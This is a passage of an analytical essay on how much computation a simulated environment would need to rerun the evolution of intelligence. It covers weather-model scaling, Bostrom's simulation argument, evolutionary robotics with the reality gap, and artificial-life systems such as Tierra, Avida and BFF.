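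Simulating a worm that can crawl takes more computation. A crude body with 20 jointed segments, each needing 50 operations per update at 100 updates per second, uses 10^5 FLOP/s. That is ten times as much as the worm's brain, and it excludes the soil. Even with bodies this simple, the total is about 10^42 FLOP.

The commenter saw this difficulty and worked out the opposite extreme, in which every worm gets a graphics card of its own. Even a modest card of 10^11 FLOP/s gives:

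10^21 worms × 10^11 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^48 FLOP

The environment would then take ten million times as much compute as the brains. Worms don't need an environment of modern video game quality, and neighbouring worms share the same soil, so the true requirement must be far lower. But the two extremes are more than seven orders of magnitude apart, and choosing an estimate between them requires deciding how realistic the worms' environment has to be.

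The same card would be a minor expense for a large animal. Cotra's figures for worms and humans both allow somewhere around one FLOP/s per synapse, or a little more. Applying that rate to other animals shows where the balance changes:

| Animal | Synapses | Brain FLOP/s | Environment ratio with a 10^11 FLOP/s card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode | 7,500 | 10^4 | 10^7 |
| Fruit fly | 5 × 10^7 | 5 × 10^7 | 2,000 |
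| Mouse | 10^11 to 10^12 | 10^11 to 10^12 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Human | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^15 | 10^-4 |

For animals smaller than about the size of a mouse, simulating a game-quality environment for each animal would take more compute than simulating its brain. Most of the compute in the evolution anchor is for brains much smaller than a mouse's.

The commenter replied that the worms probably don't matter much, and that a graphics card for each human-sized creature is closer to the truth. Ten billion such creatures could have 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, enough for near-photorealistic graphics. This may well be right about what intelligence needs. But the budget was large only because it was set as a fraction of the compute for worms' brains. If the worms are left out, their brains should be too, and the ratio of environment compute to brain compute can then get worse. Before agriculture there were fewer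 than ten million people, whose brains would take at most 10^22 FLOP/s at Cotra's rate. A graphics card for every 10-metre square of the planet would take about 500 times that. The total would still be 5 × 10^40 FLOP, below the evolution anchor, but nearly all of it would be used to simulate uninhabited terrain.

### How fine a grid the budget would buy

Weather and climate models offer a better test than games because researchers publish the models' speed and the machines used to run them. These models divide the air into cells and store the temperature, pressure, wind and moisture in each. At every time step, they calculate how each cell affects its neighbours, then update all the cells.

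Ohfuchi reports in *Global Atmospheric Simulations with the T1279L96 Resolution* that the Earth Simulator's atmosphere model, which had 96 layers of cells, ran at 2.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s over a one-day simulation. The run took 1,518 seconds, so it used nearly 4 × 10^16 FLOP per simulated day, which gives the figure of 4 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second. The model would need about 2.4 × 10^13 times as much compute to match the brains in Cotra's estimate.

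How much finer the grid could be depends on how the work grows. Halving the width of the cells means four times as many columns of air. The time steps must also be about half as long, or wind and pressure waves could cross a whole cell within one step. Together these multiply the work by eight, so it grows with the cube of the refinement. If the layers also become half as thick, the work grows sixteenfold, which is fourth-power scaling. Solving each rule for 10^25 FLOP/s gives:

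Cubic: 10 km ÷ (2.4 × 10^13)^(1/3) ≈ 0.35 metres

Fourth power: 10 km ÷ (2.4 × 10^13)^(1/4) ≈ 4.5 metres

The cubic result is not believable at this scale, because with 96 layers the cells would be about 35 centimetres wide and hundreds of metres tall, too tall to represent a gust of wind moving through a wood. Fourth-power scaling makes the cells somewhat too wide, because it keeps them as flat as they were at the start. Refining only the horizontal grid until the cells are roughly cubes, about 500 metres on a side, and then refining in every direction gives cells about 2 metres wide.

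The starting resolution is a little uncertain as well. *Kilometer-Level Coupled Modeling Using 40 Million Cores* (2024) lists the same Earth Simulator work as a 16-kilometre simulation. The model represents the air as a sum of waves, so its resolution depends on whether one counts grid points or the shortest wave it can represent. Starting from 16 kilometres makes both results about 60% coarser. The wave method also becomes less efficient than an ordinary grid as resolution rises, so the calculation assumes that programmers would switch methods.

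With these allowances, simulating the whole atmosphere would take as much compute as simulating all the brains if the cells were between about 2 and 7 metres across. With 10-metre cells, under fourth-power scaling, it would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s, or 4% of the compute for the brains. This supports the commenter's view that a card for each 10-metre square could simulate the weather with plenty to spare.

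### The finest global models

The extrapolation covers more than three orders of magnitude in cell width, so it helps to check it against newer and finer models. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) described the first global simulation of the full Earth system with cells of 1.25 kilometres, covering the atmosphere, ocean, sea ice, vegetation and the movement of carbon. On 20,480 of the chips in JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, the model simulated 145.7 days per day of running time. The work won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling.

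Klocke and colleagues don't give a count of operations, but their figures for a second machine set a ceiling. The Swiss supercomputer Alps performs 4.35 × 10^17 FLOP/s on a standard benchmark with 10,752 chips. The model used 8,192 of them and simulated 91.8 days per day, so each simulated second took at most:

4.35 × 10^17 × (8,192 ÷ 10,752) ÷ 91.8 ≈ 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP

Cubic scaling from the Earth Simulator run predicts about 2 × 10^14. The newer model includes much more than the atmosphere, and it probably performs far fewer operations than the ceiling allows, since its speed depends mainly on how quickly the chips can fetch data from memory. The arithmetic units are idle while they wait for data, so a FLOP count can understate the hardware needed to run the simulation.

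Even the ceiling is less than a billionth of the brain term. It also leads to nearly the same break-even point as before:

| Starting model | FLOP per simulated second | Cell width at 10^25 FLOP/s, cubic | Cell width at 10^25 FLOP/s, fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere, 10 km | 4 × 10^11 | 0.35 m | 4.5 m |
| Full Earth system, 1.25 km | up to 3.6 × 10^15 | 0.9 m | 5.4 m |

The Earth system model also supports cubic scaling over the range people have tried. Going from 10 kilometres to 1.25 required 64 times as many columns and shortened the atmosphere's time step from 75 seconds to 10, which makes 480 times as much work, compared with 512 times under exact cubic scaling.

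A Chinese weather model called SD3 has since simulated 205.7 days per real day with 1.5-kilometre cells on 24,576 accelerator chips, 赵 reports in *2026年度戈登·贝尔气候建模奖发布，中国企业首次入围* (2026). The report does not give the chips' speed. If they matched those in Alps, the upper limit would be about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per simulated second, close to the European figure. In daily use, SD3 produces a ten-day global forecast at 12-kilometre resolution in about 85 minutes on 12 computing nodes.

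A few runs have used finer grids. A Japanese model covered the globe with 870-metre cells in 2013, and a later version used 220-metre cells on half of the Fugaku supercomputer. Klocke and colleagues could not find performance figures for the later version. Long projections still use coarser grids. *DestinE's Climate Change Adaptation Digital Twin shortlisted for the ACM Gordon Bell*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, describes 5-kilometre climate simulations that advance about 0.6 simulated years per day, with runs covering 1990 to 2050 planned for early 2026.

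### Weather is the easy part

An animal could not live in any of these models. The land in Klocke and colleagues' model has five layers of soil, up to 11 types of plant and 21 stores of carbon for them, but the forest in a cell is only a set of quantities, without individual trees to climb or fruit to eat. Sempere raised the same reservation when he cited the weather supercomputer, noting that simulating everything below the atmosphere would take more compute.

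Physics engines can simulate tree trunks and boulders, but much of what an animal has to cope with is other organisms, which are harder to simulate. Thornburg and colleagues' simulated bacterium took up to 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the equivalent of about 7,000 graphics cards running at 10^12 FLOP/s each. A planet of game quality would have to represent microbes as fixed rates, such as the amount of decay per day or the chance of infection. That might be adequate for soil fertility, but it is more doubtful for disease, because a fixed infection rate leaves out how parasites evolve in response to their hosts.

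Another commenter on Sempere's post complained that the division into neurons and environment encourages people to overlook this. Simple organisms solve fairly hard problems with cells that are not neurons, and the division assigns all of that work to the environment. People then picture rocks and weather when they estimate the environment term, although they should include things like immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom would answer that engineers can leave out immune systems. They may be right, but the reduction in compute then depends on a theory about which selection pressures produced intelligence, which a weather model can't test.

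### Computing detail only where creatures look

Most games don't compute what the player cannot see. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the same idea to whole worlds in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001). He argued that we may well be living in a computer simulation unless advanced civilizations almost never run simulations of their ancestors. To show that simulating human history would be computationally feasible, he proposed that the simulation need only be good enough that the people in it notice nothing wrong.

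A simulation of this quality can skip most of the universe, leaving out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and storing distant stars in highly compressed form. In inhabited areas it might have to track visible objects continuously, but it could fill in microscopic detail when somebody was about to look through a microscope. Computers might have to be simulated down to individual logic elements, because people can check their results even when nobody watches the steps that produce them. If somebody noticed an error, the operators could edit that person's memory or rewind the simulation a few seconds and try again. Bostrom concluded that brains would require the most computation, and estimated that simulating all of human history would take roughly 10^32 to 10^35 operations.

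In a rerun of evolution, animals must live or die for roughly the right reasons, whereas the people in Bostrom's simulation must have believable experiences. The rerun is easier in one respect, since worms have no instruments that could reveal missing detail and nobody has to edit their memories. But a gut parasite, a slow poison or a drought that began in the next valley can kill an animal that never perceives the cause. Computing detail on demand therefore works well for things that affect an animal only through its senses, such as the look of a distant hill, but poorly for everything else.

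The saving also depends on how crowded the world is. If each of ten billion human-sized creatures had a detailed 10-metre square around it, the squares would cover 0.2% of the Earth's surface, and leaving the rest coarse would reduce the compute for terrain by a factor of about 500. But an average square metre has two million nematodes under it, so a simulation that included them could leave almost none of the ground coarse. The technique therefore helps most when the simulation already leaves out small animals.

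Sempere accepted the basic idea in his reply to the commenter, but had some practical worries. Things move from one 10-metre square to another, so the program would have to handle the boundaries. A world that is detailed in some places and vague in others might not stay consistent. There would also be a trade-off with memory.

Dividing a simulated planet among many chips looks manageable. Climate models already split the globe among thousands of chips, which exchange the values along the edges of their regions at every step. When Klocke and colleagues made the problem 64 times larger and added chips in proportion, the model kept about 90% of its efficiency. The ocean was harder to divide because part of its calculation links every region to every other. Sempere suggested that the world could instead be a series of separate 10-metre rooms. That would simplify the computing, but it would also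 stop migration and confine each population to a space smaller than many animals' daily range.

The memory needed for the environment also looks manageable compared with what the brains need. If animals dig burrows or fell trees and then leave the area, the program must store those changes to preserve them. Storing one byte for every square centimetre of the Earth's surface would take 5 × 10^18 bytes, over half a million times the 8 tebibytes that the 1.25-kilometre Earth system model needs for its variables. But storing one byte for each synapse of 10^21 nematodes would take 7.5 × 10^24 bytes, more than a million times as much as the surface.

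Consistency is the hardest of the three. A program can use little compute to run a coarse model of the whole planet and add detail around the animals, so a storm in one valley can still flood the next. This approach works less well for ecology. If wolves are absent from a region for a century, the deer, the grass and the diseases of the deer all keep changing, and a program that fills in the region when the wolves return can only approximate the result. It can't just generate new deer, because their genes should reflect a hundred years of selection. The program has to simulate any population whose evolution matters continuously, even when it is unobserved.

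### The least detailed world that would suffice

Sempere proposed settling the matter by first finding the least detailed world in which natural selection would probably still produce intelligence, then working out how much compute that world needs. The second step is mostly engineering, but Ahuja and Schmidt abandoned the first as too speculative.

Before giving up, Ahuja and Schmidt considered simulating the world only as finely as a human, or the human ancestor with the sharpest senses, could perceive it. A person with good eyesight can distinguish details of about 0.3 millimetres at a distance of one metre. Covering the Earth's surface with patches of that size would take some 6 × 10^21 patches, and 10^25 FLOP/s would allow nearly 2,000 operations per second for each. That might be enough to simulate the surface, but not everything above and below it.

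They rejected the idea because it ignores species, such as microorganisms, that never became intelligent but strongly affected those that did. Our ancestors could not see bacteria, yet bacteria made their food decay and their wounds fester. A standard based on human senses would leave bacteria out regardless of whether they mattered.

The discussion under Sempere's post did not settle the question either. One commenter thought that a rerun might look like an AI playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time, with the environment taking no larger a share of the compute than in ordinary training. In a separate discussion, another commenter pointed out that one person wrote the core of Minecraft in two years of spare time, and argued that a small team with 10 to 100 million dollars could build a world as complex as the one our ancestors lived in. Minecraft shows that a small amount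 of code can generate a large and varied landscape, but its players are already intelligent, so their success there is little evidence of whether intelligence could evolve in such a landscape.

A third commenter cited the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who has written on how complex environments favour the evolution of cognition, and warned that game worlds may drastically understate the complexity of species evolving together. The commenter doubted that AI would need such complexity. But a generous upper bound should include the details of natural history unless there is evidence that they are unnecessary, and a simulation that uses graphics cards for terrain and represents microbes as rates omits many of them.

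## Robots evolved in hardware and in crude simulators

Engineers could avoid simulating soil, weather and microbes by evolving robots in the physical world. The environment would then require no compute, although a computer would still have to run the robots' brains. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that robots able to survive and reproduce in the wild would be very hard to build. They add that the robots would evolve in real time, so repeating important evolutionary steps might take millions of years.

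### Evolution in real time

The running time depends on four quantities:

time = generations × (candidates per generation ÷ robots) × length of one test

Nobody knows how many generations a rerun of evolution would need. Suppose it needs 100 million, one for every six years since the first nervous systems, with 10,000 candidates in each generation.

| Robots | Length of one test | Running time |
|---|---|---|
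| 10,000 | 1 hour | 11,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 270,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1 month | 8 million years |
| 100 | 1 month | 800 million years |

Adding robots helps only until there is one for every candidate, because a generation can't begin before the previous one has finished its tests. An hour of testing is also too short for a robot that has to learn before its intelligence can be measured. On these assumptions, millions of years is a fair guess.

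Even simple behaviours evolve slowly in hardware. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot about six centimetres across. Learning to move around without collisions took 100 generations of 39 minutes each, or 65 hours. Batteries also run down, machines break, and a person or a mechanism has to return the robot to its starting point.

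Evolving robots' bodies in hardware adds the work of building each new body. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) describes an experiment on the origin of backbones, in which three tadpole-like robots competed to reach a light in a water tank. The genome specified only the stiffness and length of the tail, yet the researchers had to make each new generation's tails by hand from gelatine.

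### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

Circuits are much quicker to build and test than robots if software can rewire the chip. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used such a chip to evolve the wiring of a 10-by-10 block of small logic cells. A string of 1,800 bits described the circuit completely. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

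Thompson's circuit had to time waves without a clock, using cells that responded in a few nanoseconds, around 100,000 times faster than the waves. A clock would have made the task trivial. He evolved a population of 50 for 5,000 generations. Each test took five seconds, so the tests alone took about two weeks. By around generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then held cells at fixed values to see which mattered. Only 32 of the 100 did, and some of those had no wired path to the output. He suspected they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A logic simulator would have left this out, because it treats each cell as an ideal switch that affects others only through wires. Predicting the circuit's behaviour properly would have required equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon involved.

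The circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked across the 10-degree range of temperatures to which it had been exposed, but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%, and evolution took another 100 generations to restore perfect performance.

Thompson's experiment shows that evolution can exploit physics that no programmer thought to model. It is much weaker evidence that such physics is necessary, because the chip's electrical quirks served the function of a clock, which a designer could easily have supplied.

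Another hardware experiment raises a harder problem for simulation. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, from ten transistors. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. But some high-scoring circuits generated no stable signal. They were radio receivers that used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers.

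Bird and Layzell argue that evolving a new sense in this way is practically impossible in a simulation. The programmer has to decide in advance what exists in the world and how each stimulus affects a sensor, so evolution can only select among the options provided. In *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems* (2003), Taylor discusses a model meant to overcome this limit by softening the boundary between organism and environment. Simulating every molecule would also avoid the limit, but would take the enormous amount of computation already estimated.

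Animals acquired senses by reusing existing body parts. Bones in the mammalian ear descend from parts that once supported gills and later jaws. A programmer could skip that history by providing eyes and ears from the start. The simulation would then lack any sense the programmer failed to think of, and it is unclear whether intelligence needs such a sense.

### The reality gap

Evolution also exploits errors in a simulator. A controller may score well because of a quirk in the simulation and then fail on a real robot, a problem that roboticists call the reality gap. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that such failures were "a near certainty".

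Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how the amount of random noise in a simulator affects the problem. They measured a Khepera's sensors and motors, built a simulator from the measurements, and evolved controllers with no noise, realistic noise or twice the realistic amount. They ran each version five times for each of two tasks, then scored how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation:

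| Noise in the simulator | Match when avoiding obstacles (out of 10) | Match when seeking light (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Realistic | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The experimenters assigned the scores themselves, and five runs is a small sample, but individual failures show what went wrong. One controller from the noiseless simulator circled the room by turning exactly 90 degrees each time, which the real robot could not do. Another, evolved with doubled noise, needed that noise to push its sensor readings over a threshold. Without the extra noise, the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into a wall.

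Simulated evolution could produce intelligence without a robot, since the intelligent creature might live entirely inside the computer. The reality gap, the difference between a simulator and the physical world, still matters because generations spent adapting to the simulator's errors may contribute nothing to general intelligence.

A more accurate simulator is the obvious remedy, but Winfield's rule is that each extra 1% of fidelity takes far more than 1% extra work, counting both programming and computation. He compares the problem to hi-fi audio, where reproducing a Stradivarius perfectly would cost more than hiring the violin and a great violinist. He gives no measurements, but his rule fits weather models, which need steeply more computation as their resolution increases.

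### Simulating only what the behaviour needs

Jakobi instead made the simulator as crude as he could. His minimal simulations model only the interactions that a chosen behaviour requires, such as how a robot's wheels respond to its motors. Everything else in the simulation varies randomly from trial to trial. A controller that relies on these arbitrary features will do well in some trials and badly in others, so selection favours controllers that ignore them. The necessary interactions also vary slightly between trials, which forces controllers to tolerate errors in the model.

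The timing of the changes matters because controllers can evolve to depend on noise if the same noise is present in every trial, as the jittering robot did.

In his first test, a Khepera robot drove down a corridor past a light on one side, then had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator had about 300 lines of code and contained no junction. Partway through each trial, the program moved the virtual robot from one straight corridor into the middle of another, facing a wall. At a real junction the robot would have an opening behind it, so the program randomised what its sensors detected there.

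Evolution took about four hours on a workstation, compared with more than 17 months for the same trials on a real robot. The resulting controller succeeded in all 60 real trials. In a second experiment, a camera-equipped robot had to approach a triangle and avoid a square under flashing disco lights. It succeeded in 195 of 200 trials after 12 hours of simulated evolution, which would have taken three years in hardware.

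The description of the corridor simulator allows a rough estimate of its environment ratio. Updating the robot's position and sensors takes perhaps 100 operations, ten times a second, or 1,000 FLOP/s. The robot's ten-neuron network needs about 600 FLOP/s, so even this simple environment takes slightly more compute than the brain. Cotra allots 10^4 FLOP/s to a nematode's brain, and an environment this simple would add only a tenth to that. But a nematode would need a more complex environment, because the corridor supports only one behaviour and a worm has to feed, mate and escape from predators.

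Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* describes a different shortcut, used for an eight-legged robot. It is difficult to simulate legs colliding or the belly dragging along the ground, but neither happens when the robot walks well. His simulator was therefore accurate only for good walking and penalised everything else. It simulated 11 weeks of robot time in 14 hours, and he reports that the controllers worked on the real robot. He concedes that for many robots and behaviours, the relevant dynamics may not be obvious in advance.

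### Domain randomisation

Roboticists now use a method closely related to Jakobi's, called domain randomisation. In an influential early example from 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a neural network to locate objects using simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. If the simulated scenes vary enough, the network should process a real scene as one more variation.

Most current systems train a controller, called a policy, through trial and error with rewards instead of evolution. Randomising the simulator makes training harder but can produce a more adaptable policy. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a simulated drone trained to balance a pole, either with fixed physics or with mass, inertia and motor response varying by up to 10%. The policy trained with variation scored slightly lower during training, but when both policies were tested under varied physics, it averaged 643, compared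 with 440 for the policy trained with fixed physics. The comparison was done entirely in simulation.

Training a robot in a single skill can take little compute. *MorFiC* (2026) reports training a four-legged robot's walking policy in about two hours on a laptop's graphics chip. *Learning Multi-Humanoid Pickup and Transport via Decentralized Object-Centric Control* (2026) reports training humanoid robots to lift and carry objects, first alone and then in pairs, in about 200 hours on one desktop graphics card.

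Results on real robots vary widely. In *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026), robot arms trained only in simulation succeeded in 21 of 24 real trials, with objects laid out very differently from the training scenes. The software gave the policy a geometric description of each scene. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports an average success rate of only 35% across four tasks with ten trials each, though its model still did better than comparison systems trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations per task. Training the model took about 2,900 chip-hours (40 high-end chips for about 72 hours), but most of that computation was probably for the large neural network, not for simulating the world.

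These numbers come from small trials on different tasks, so they can't establish how success depends on compute. They are consistent with *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey that reports many successful transfers in walking, navigation and handling objects but still lists the gap among the field's most pressing problems.

### Knowing which features matter

All these methods depend on a designer's knowledge of the task. In *HERO* (2026), for example, a humanoid robot's hands shook rapidly unless the hand's mass was varied randomly during training. The researchers could correct this because they knew what a steady hand looked like and because their simulator included the hand's mass, since they could not have varied a property that it lacked.

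Jakobi's procedure begins with a precise definition of the behaviour to evolve. Nobody can define general intelligence as precisely as turning left at a junction, or list the interactions with the world that produced it. A successful transfer from simulation to a real robot shows that the evolved behaviour works in reality, but not what else might have evolved in a richer world. Jakobi accepts that minimal simulations deprive evolution of opportunities the designer has not considered.

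He argues, reasonably, that complex behaviour need not require a complex simulator, because the amount of computation depends on the robot's interactions with its environment, which can stay simple while the behaviour becomes more elaborate. His corridor program could present a long maze, with a series of lights to memorise, using almost no extra computation per simulated second. He also cites research suggesting that insects often achieve complex behaviour through simple interactions. A world for evolving memory or planning could therefore plausibly run on little computation, but a designer would still have to choose those abilities in advance.

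Randomising everything that might matter is risky because, as Jakobi notes, reliable controllers may never evolve if conditions vary too much. This happened in his triangle experiment when he first used the type of network that had worked in earlier hardware experiments, and he had to switch to another type.

A compromise would be to run most generations in crude simulators and only a few in hardware. In one experiment that Jakobi and colleagues cite, controllers transferred badly to a real Khepera but recovered after a few more generations of evolution on the robot. In *Physical Scaffolding Accelerates the Evolution of Robot Behavior*, Buckingham and Bongard (2017) propose moving robots through increasingly realistic simulators and then into the physical world, using data from each stage to improve the one before.

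This could make the timescale manageable. If only one generation in a million took place in hardware, the earlier example would need 100 physical generations, or about eight years with month-long tests. But physical testing can only refine what the simulators have already produced. If the crude simulators never select for an ability, the hardware stage may have nothing to improve.

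## Digital organisms in abstract worlds

Jakobi's simulators were crude, but they still had to imitate part of a real robot's surroundings. Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike processes in computers, often drop that requirement and invent the rules of a world. Some of these worlds are a block of computer memory, without space, weather or bodies. They need very little computation, so they offer a test of how far evolution can get with almost no physical environment.

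### Tierra

The biologist Tom Ray described the best-known world of this kind, Tierra, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). It contains short programs that copy themselves within a shared memory of 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own simulated processor, and Tierra runs a few instructions of each in turn. When the memory is nearly full, Tierra deletes programs, mostly the oldest and those that have made the most errors. Programs that copy themselves quickly and reliably therefore leave more descendants, and Ray set no other goal for them.

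Tierra also flips random bits as programs copy themselves, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. In ordinary machine code, almost any such change would break the program. Ray therefore designed a language of only 32 instructions, in which a program finds a piece of code by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern instead of giving an exact address. Programs can read and run their neighbours' code but can't overwrite it.

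Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. One mutation could make it miscalculate its length and produce an offspring of 45 instructions that lacked the copying routine. The offspring could still reproduce by running a neighbour's routine, which made it a parasite. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions executed. Resistant hosts of 79 instructions then evolved, followed by a parasite of 51 instructions that overcame their resistance. Other hosts evolved into hyper-parasites, which took over the processor of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves. After the hyper-parasites had wiped out the parasites, shorter programs evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Cheats of 27 instructions then evolved that exploited this cooperation.

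Ray did not design these relationships. They arose because each program was part of the others' environment, and simulating that part of an environment takes no computation beyond running the organisms themselves.

But the changes became less dramatic. Ray's longest runs lasted up to 2.86 billion executed instructions. Programs around 80 instructions long dominated for at least the first 178 million executed instructions, then gave way to programs of roughly 400 to 800 instructions over the course of a million or two more. Ray never saw these communities move on to much larger or smaller programs, and a few died out. One run that favoured large programs produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions, but they had no reported abilities beyond reproduction.

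The larger computers Ray used ran about a million Tierra instructions a minute, so the longest run took about two days. His 20-megahertz laptop ran 12 million an hour, or one every 6,000 clock cycles. Some of that overhead came from emulating the programs' own processors, so it doesn't translate directly into an environment ratio. Still, a world without physics can take far more computation to run than its inhabitants' instructions would take alone.

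### Rewarding the intermediate steps

Tierra did not reward programs for computing anything unrelated to reproduction. Avida, a later system, gives extra processor time to programs that perform useful calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to test how a complex ability evolves.

The ability was a logic function called EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Avida's language has only one logical instruction, "not and", and a program must use it at least five times to perform EQU. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. They also rewarded eight simpler functions, with larger rewards for harder functions. Performing the easiest function doubled a program's running speed, while performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

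Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but perform no logic, and evolved for about 16,000 generations. The researchers varied only which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The last group failed because selection did not preserve the simpler functions from which EQU could be built. Its populations had more chances to find EQU, producing 21.5 million different genomes on average, compared with 12.2 million when every function earned a reward. In one population that the researchers traced step by step, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for it, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. No particular simpler function was essential, since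 EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 reward schemes that left out one or two of them.

Changing only the list of rewards in Avida, which has almost no physics, raised the success rate from zero to nearly half. The arrangement of rewards can therefore matter more than physical detail, which supports Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion of tests that gradually get harder. Assigning these rewards also takes little computation, because Avida only has to compare a program's output with the right answer.

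The difficulty is knowing what to reward. Lenski and colleagues could rank their functions by counting logical operations, but nobody has a similar list of steps towards general intelligence. They also rewarded only nine functions, so a program that performed all nine could earn nothing by learning a tenth. They anticipated the objection that rewarding simpler functions had rigged the experiment, and answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but there is still an argument for richer worlds. In nature, useful intermediate stages arose without anyone having to list them, and a designer who can't list them might hope that the same would happen in a sufficiently detailed world.

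### Bodies, terrain and physics

Karl Sims took a step towards such worlds in 1994, when he evolved creatures in a simulation of rigid-body physics. Their bodies were made of jointed blocks and evolved together with the circuits that controlled them. Some creatures evolved to swim or walk, and others to compete for possession of a cube. The simulated physics allowed strategies that were impossible in Tierra, such as paddling or pinning down a rival. But Sims chose the task and the score, so, as in Avida, selection did not favour abilities unrelated to the task.

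Larry Yaeger's Polyworld, from the same year, had simpler bodies and no such score. Creatures controlled by neural networks had to find food and reproduce on their own. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) lists predation and cooperation among the behaviours that developed. Polyworld combined Tierra's open competition with a simple space that creatures could move through.

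In 2019, Rui Wang and colleagues introduced POET, in which the terrain evolves too. Simulated two-legged walkers have to cross obstacle courses. The program alters existing courses, for instance by widening a gap or roughening the ground, and keeps the new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It trains a walker on each course and regularly tries walkers from one course on another. Some of the resulting walkers could cross courses that walkers trained on those courses from scratch could not. The physics was the same in both cases, so the advantage came from earlier training on other courses, much as Avida's programs needed the simpler functions. But POET can vary only the obstacles that its designers provided, so its courses will never include a predator or a tool.

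Detailed physics also limits how many creatures a computer can simulate. *Microcosmos* (Tensen, Regan and colleagues, 2026) describes a world designed to reduce this problem. Its creatures are flexible chains swimming in a two-dimensional fluid. The program avoids comparing every particle with every other, so the running time grows only in proportion to the number of particles. Tests used up to 500,000 particles on a single GPU. Evolution has so far produced a variety of swimming styles and creatures that swim towards food. Birth, death and interactions among many creatures are still future work.

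### Self-replicators from random programs

Ray and Lenski both started with a program that could already copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) instead started with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes, each treated as a program in BFF, a very simple language whose programs can rewrite themselves. The computer repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result for up to 8,192 steps and separated them again. Nothing rewarded copying, yet in 40% of 1,000 runs self-copying programs took over the population within 16,000 rounds.

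In a variant based on the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s, several kinds of self-copying program coexisted until more efficient copiers displaced them. In another variant, which used the language Forth, lasting replicators typically appeared after about 180 billion instructions. This took one minute at three billion instructions a second. At that rate, executing as many instructions as Ray's longest run would take about one second.

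Whether replicators arose depended on the language. None arose from random programs in SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, even after billions of executions. When the researchers inserted a handwritten replicator, its copies often took over, so SUBLEQ could sustain replication. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write was 60 bytes, much longer than the first replicators in the other languages, and they suspect that this length is a large part of why none arose.

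Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. A follow-up by some of the same researchers undermines that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a direct test for self-copying and counted how many programs each method had to try before finding the first replicator:

| Method | Programs tried on average |
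|---|---|
| Random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs interacting in BFF | 5 million |
| Random strings, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one useful number added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction needed about 53 times as many programs as the best random method to find a replicator. (The paper gives a factor of 25, which is consistent with counting interactions instead of programs, since each interaction produces two programs.) A replicator still needs interaction to spread, but interaction is not an especially good way to find one. Choosing the right mix of bytes helped far more, though it required a person who understood the language.

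### Larger populations and automated search

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated a world similar to Polyworld with more than 60,000 creatures, each with its own neural network. The creatures live on a grid of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares, where they must find water, energy and the material they need to produce offspring. Their networks change only through mutation during reproduction.

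In one world, creatures that wandered inland died there, and their bodies gradually moved most of the food away from the water. Populations with a built-in compass evolved to travel inland, eat and return to the water. This happened in every run on grids at least 256 squares wide, but less reliably on smaller grids, where populations were also more likely to die out. In another world, creatures that could see evolved to forage more efficiently. They attacked less often than blind creatures, but about three-quarters of their attacks killed.

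The largest runs took about ten hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Running the creatures' brains, 60,000 networks of up to 25,000 parameters each, for two million time steps needed at most about 6 × 10^15 FLOP, which the chip could perform in several seconds at full speed. Even reading every network from memory at every step would add up to only about half an hour. Updating the grid and what the creatures sensed therefore probably took most of the ten hours, so simulating this simple world may have taken several times as much computing time as running the brains in it.

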